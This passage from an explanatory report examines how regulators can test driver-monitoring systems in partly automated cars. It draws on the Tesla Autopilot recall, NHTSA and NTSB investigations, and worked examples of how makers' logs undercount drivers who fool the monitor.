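The remedy was a software update. According to recall text quoted by Teslarati, it made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the automated steering, and eventually suspended drivers from using that feature if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive. The changes depended on the car's hardware.

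Software fixes reach cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 cars as remedied in the first-quarter 2024 report, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. These figures include cars that did not need the remedy, and they don't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The agency opened it in April 2024, months after the recall, following 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. Tesla had also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The company had issued other updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the remedy.

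The most specific reason for concern comes from NHTSA's tests. With the cabin camera obscured, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This suggests that a driver who covered the camera could avoid any improvement in how soon the warnings began. The result covers only the start of the warnings in cars with obscured cameras, so it does not show that the update was useless.

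The 20 crashes are harder to interpret, since no alert prevents every crash. Judging the update requires comparing the number of crashes per mile with Autopilot on before and after it. A fall from 25 crashes to 20 over the same mileage could easily be chance, but a fall from 40 to 20 probably would not be. Tesla has the best data on how far its customers drive with Autopilot, so NHTSA depends on the company for the mileage figures it needs to tell whether the remedy worked.

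NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In September 2026, a Democratic member of the US House urged the agency to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

A regulator could check a remedy much faster by designing the test before the update went out. Testers would keep some cars on the old software, try the same attacks and ordinary lapses of attention on both versions, and repeat the tests with every optional part of the remedy switched on and then off. They would also report results for the settings a reluctant owner would choose.

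### What crash investigations can reach

Investigators of a single crash can examine the driver's behaviour in more detail than any fleet statistic provides. In the last seconds before the San Antonio crash, the monitor classed the driver as attentive, so a search of Ford's data for inattentive drivers would have missed those seconds. Investigators found the error only because they had another source.

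Such investigations are slow. The two fatal Ford crashes happened in early 2024, and the NTSB published its report two years later, by which time the software in new cars may have changed several times. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order a recall. Crashes are also a biased sample of use, because investigators never learn of a driver who fools a monitor every day without crashing.

NHTSA can look at groups of crashes and has more power to act. In March 2026 it escalated an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which still requires a driver to watch the road. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency was examining nine crashes in which the software did not quickly alert drivers that fog or other poor conditions were affecting the car's cameras. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.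 It concerns how well the car monitors its cameras rather than the driver's attention, but a late alert causes the same problem for a driver who has stopped watching.

Tesla told NHTSA that three of the nine crashes would not have occurred with newer software. To check that claim, outsiders would need the old software, the new software and the crash data, which they are unlikely to get from the public file. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, but the agency could publish the software versions, the time of each alert and its test results without revealing any code.

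### What a maker's own logs leave out

UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to submit reports after sale. These reports improve on testing a single sample car because a carmaker can collect data from every trip, but a monitor can log only the inattention and attacks it detects.

Suppose that the maker of the Alder reports one circumvention attempt per 10,000 trips. If false alarms are negligible, the true rate is:

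> True rate = logged rate ÷ share of attempts that the monitor detects

The same report is compatible with very different numbers of attempts:

| Share of attempts detected | True rate | Attempts in a million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 trips | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 trips | 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 trips | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 trips | 10,000 |

In each case, the log contains the same 100 entries. Data from ten times as many trips would make the logged rate more precise, but would not help determine which row is correct. The maker cannot learn the detection rate from the log either, since it records missed attempts as ordinary trips by attentive drivers.

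Trends in logged attempts can also mislead. Suppose the Alder's monitor detects 10% of attempts while most attackers cover the camera. Attackers then switch to model heads, of which it detects 2%, and twice as many drivers try to fool it. The true rate doubles from 10 to 20 attempts per 10,000 trips, but the logged rate falls from 1 to 0.4. The maker could then report a 60% fall in circumvention in good faith.

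False alarms make the figure too high. If half the Alder's log entries came from attentive drivers in thick glasses, the true rate would be half what the formula gives. A useful report to an authority would therefore include the detection rate and false-alarm rate from independent tests of the same software version, and the number of trips on which the camera could not read the driver's face. Without these, the authority could not tell whether a low count means that few drivers cheat or that the monitor rarely detects cheating.

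### Finding the missed attempts

Researchers can estimate the missing detection rate with a second camera that the monitor does not control. Suppose they fit one to enough Alders to observe 100 circumvention attempts, and find ten of them in the cars' own logs. The monitor then detects about 10% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. Dividing the logged rate above by each end of that interval puts the true rate between about 1 in 1,800 trips and 1 in 500.

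If drivers try to fool the monitor on 1 in 1,000 trips, observing 100 attempts would take about 100,000 trips. The Tesla trial covered 1,233 trips with Autopilot. If attempts were spread evenly over trips, a trial of that size would have about a 29% chance of recording none. But someone who has bought a model head probably uses it repeatedly. If one driver in a thousand cheats on every trip, a group of 14 drivers has a 98.6% chance of including no cheat. Month-long trials are therefore good for measuring adaptation, which is common, but not circumvention, which may be concentrated among a few people.

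A second camera also misses some of what drivers do. For about a third of the first-stage alerts in the Tesla trial, analysts could not code where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. They could not code it for 11 of the 16 lockouts, the most serious events. Darkness and sunglasses can also make it hard for the car's own camera to monitor the driver. If both cameras miss the same attempts to fool the monitor, comparing them will make the monitor look better than it is.

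The largest obstacle is privacy. The cars in the Tesla trial recorded the driver's face, the seat area, the road, the location and sound. Volunteers can agree to this for a month, though their passengers may not have had much choice. No regulator could reasonably demand it of every owner. The EU's limits on recording inside the car would also restrict what data the built-in system could provide. People who agree to be filmed may also differ from those who refuse. If 30% of owners refused and cheated five times as often as the rest, and a study found 1 attempt per 1,000 trips among those who agreed, the true average would be 2.2.

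Roadside observers do not have to rely on volunteers. From a bridge or a passing car, they can count drivers who are holding a phone or appear to be asleep. They do not need names or number plates, so they intrude little on privacy. But they see each driver for only a second or two, struggle at night and usually cannot tell whether the automation is on. They might spot an artefact in front of the monitoring camera, but if they missed it, they would record the car as having none.

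Crash data can be collected without volunteers and include the cases that matter most, but they arrive late, and the monitor's record may contain the same mistake it made about the driver before the crash. An authority could combine a small second-camera study with roadside counts and crash investigations, and treat large disagreements between them as a reason to investigate further. The second-camera study should come first because only it directly measures what the monitor misses while the automation is on.

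### Which updates need a new test

The cars in the Tesla trial ran 12 versions of the software. Testing ten types of artefact thoroughly enough for a 5% bound on each takes about 49 hours of driving in one set of conditions, so testing all 12 versions would take nearly 600 hours. Auditors cannot run a full test after every update, and most updates do not need one.

The choice should depend on what changed:

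| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained face or gaze software | Every class of camera attack, and false alarms across a range of faces |
| Time limits, alerts or lockouts | Alert timing, with both long and interrupted looks away; false alarms if the rule is stricter |
| New ways to satisfy an alert, or a new way of combining sensors | Attacks on each sensor and on pairs of sensors |
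| What happens when the camera cannot see | Covered cameras, obscured faces and artificial faces |
| Automation that works on more roads or asks less of the driver | A road trial of how drivers adapt |
| Monitoring switched on in a new country | False alarms with local drivers, and circumvention products on sale there |
| Maps, music or other unrelated features | A short check using attacks that earlier versions only just resisted |

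The fifth row is easy to overlook because the monitor may be unchanged. But an update that improves the automation can make the same monitor less adequate. Volvo's first update, for example, kept the automated steering active through curves and past exits where it used to cut out, and each interruption had given drivers a reason to look up.

An auditor can't rely on release notes to spot these changes. The dealers' paperwork for the Volvo updates gave little detail, and one of the researchers noticed the difference in steering on a test drive. Makers should have to tell the authority about any change to the monitor or to what the driver must do while using the automation, including changes to stored settings. The short check in the last row can catch some changes that the maker failed to declare. If an attack that used to fail now works, the full test should follow, and the old verdict should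 not count until that test is complete.
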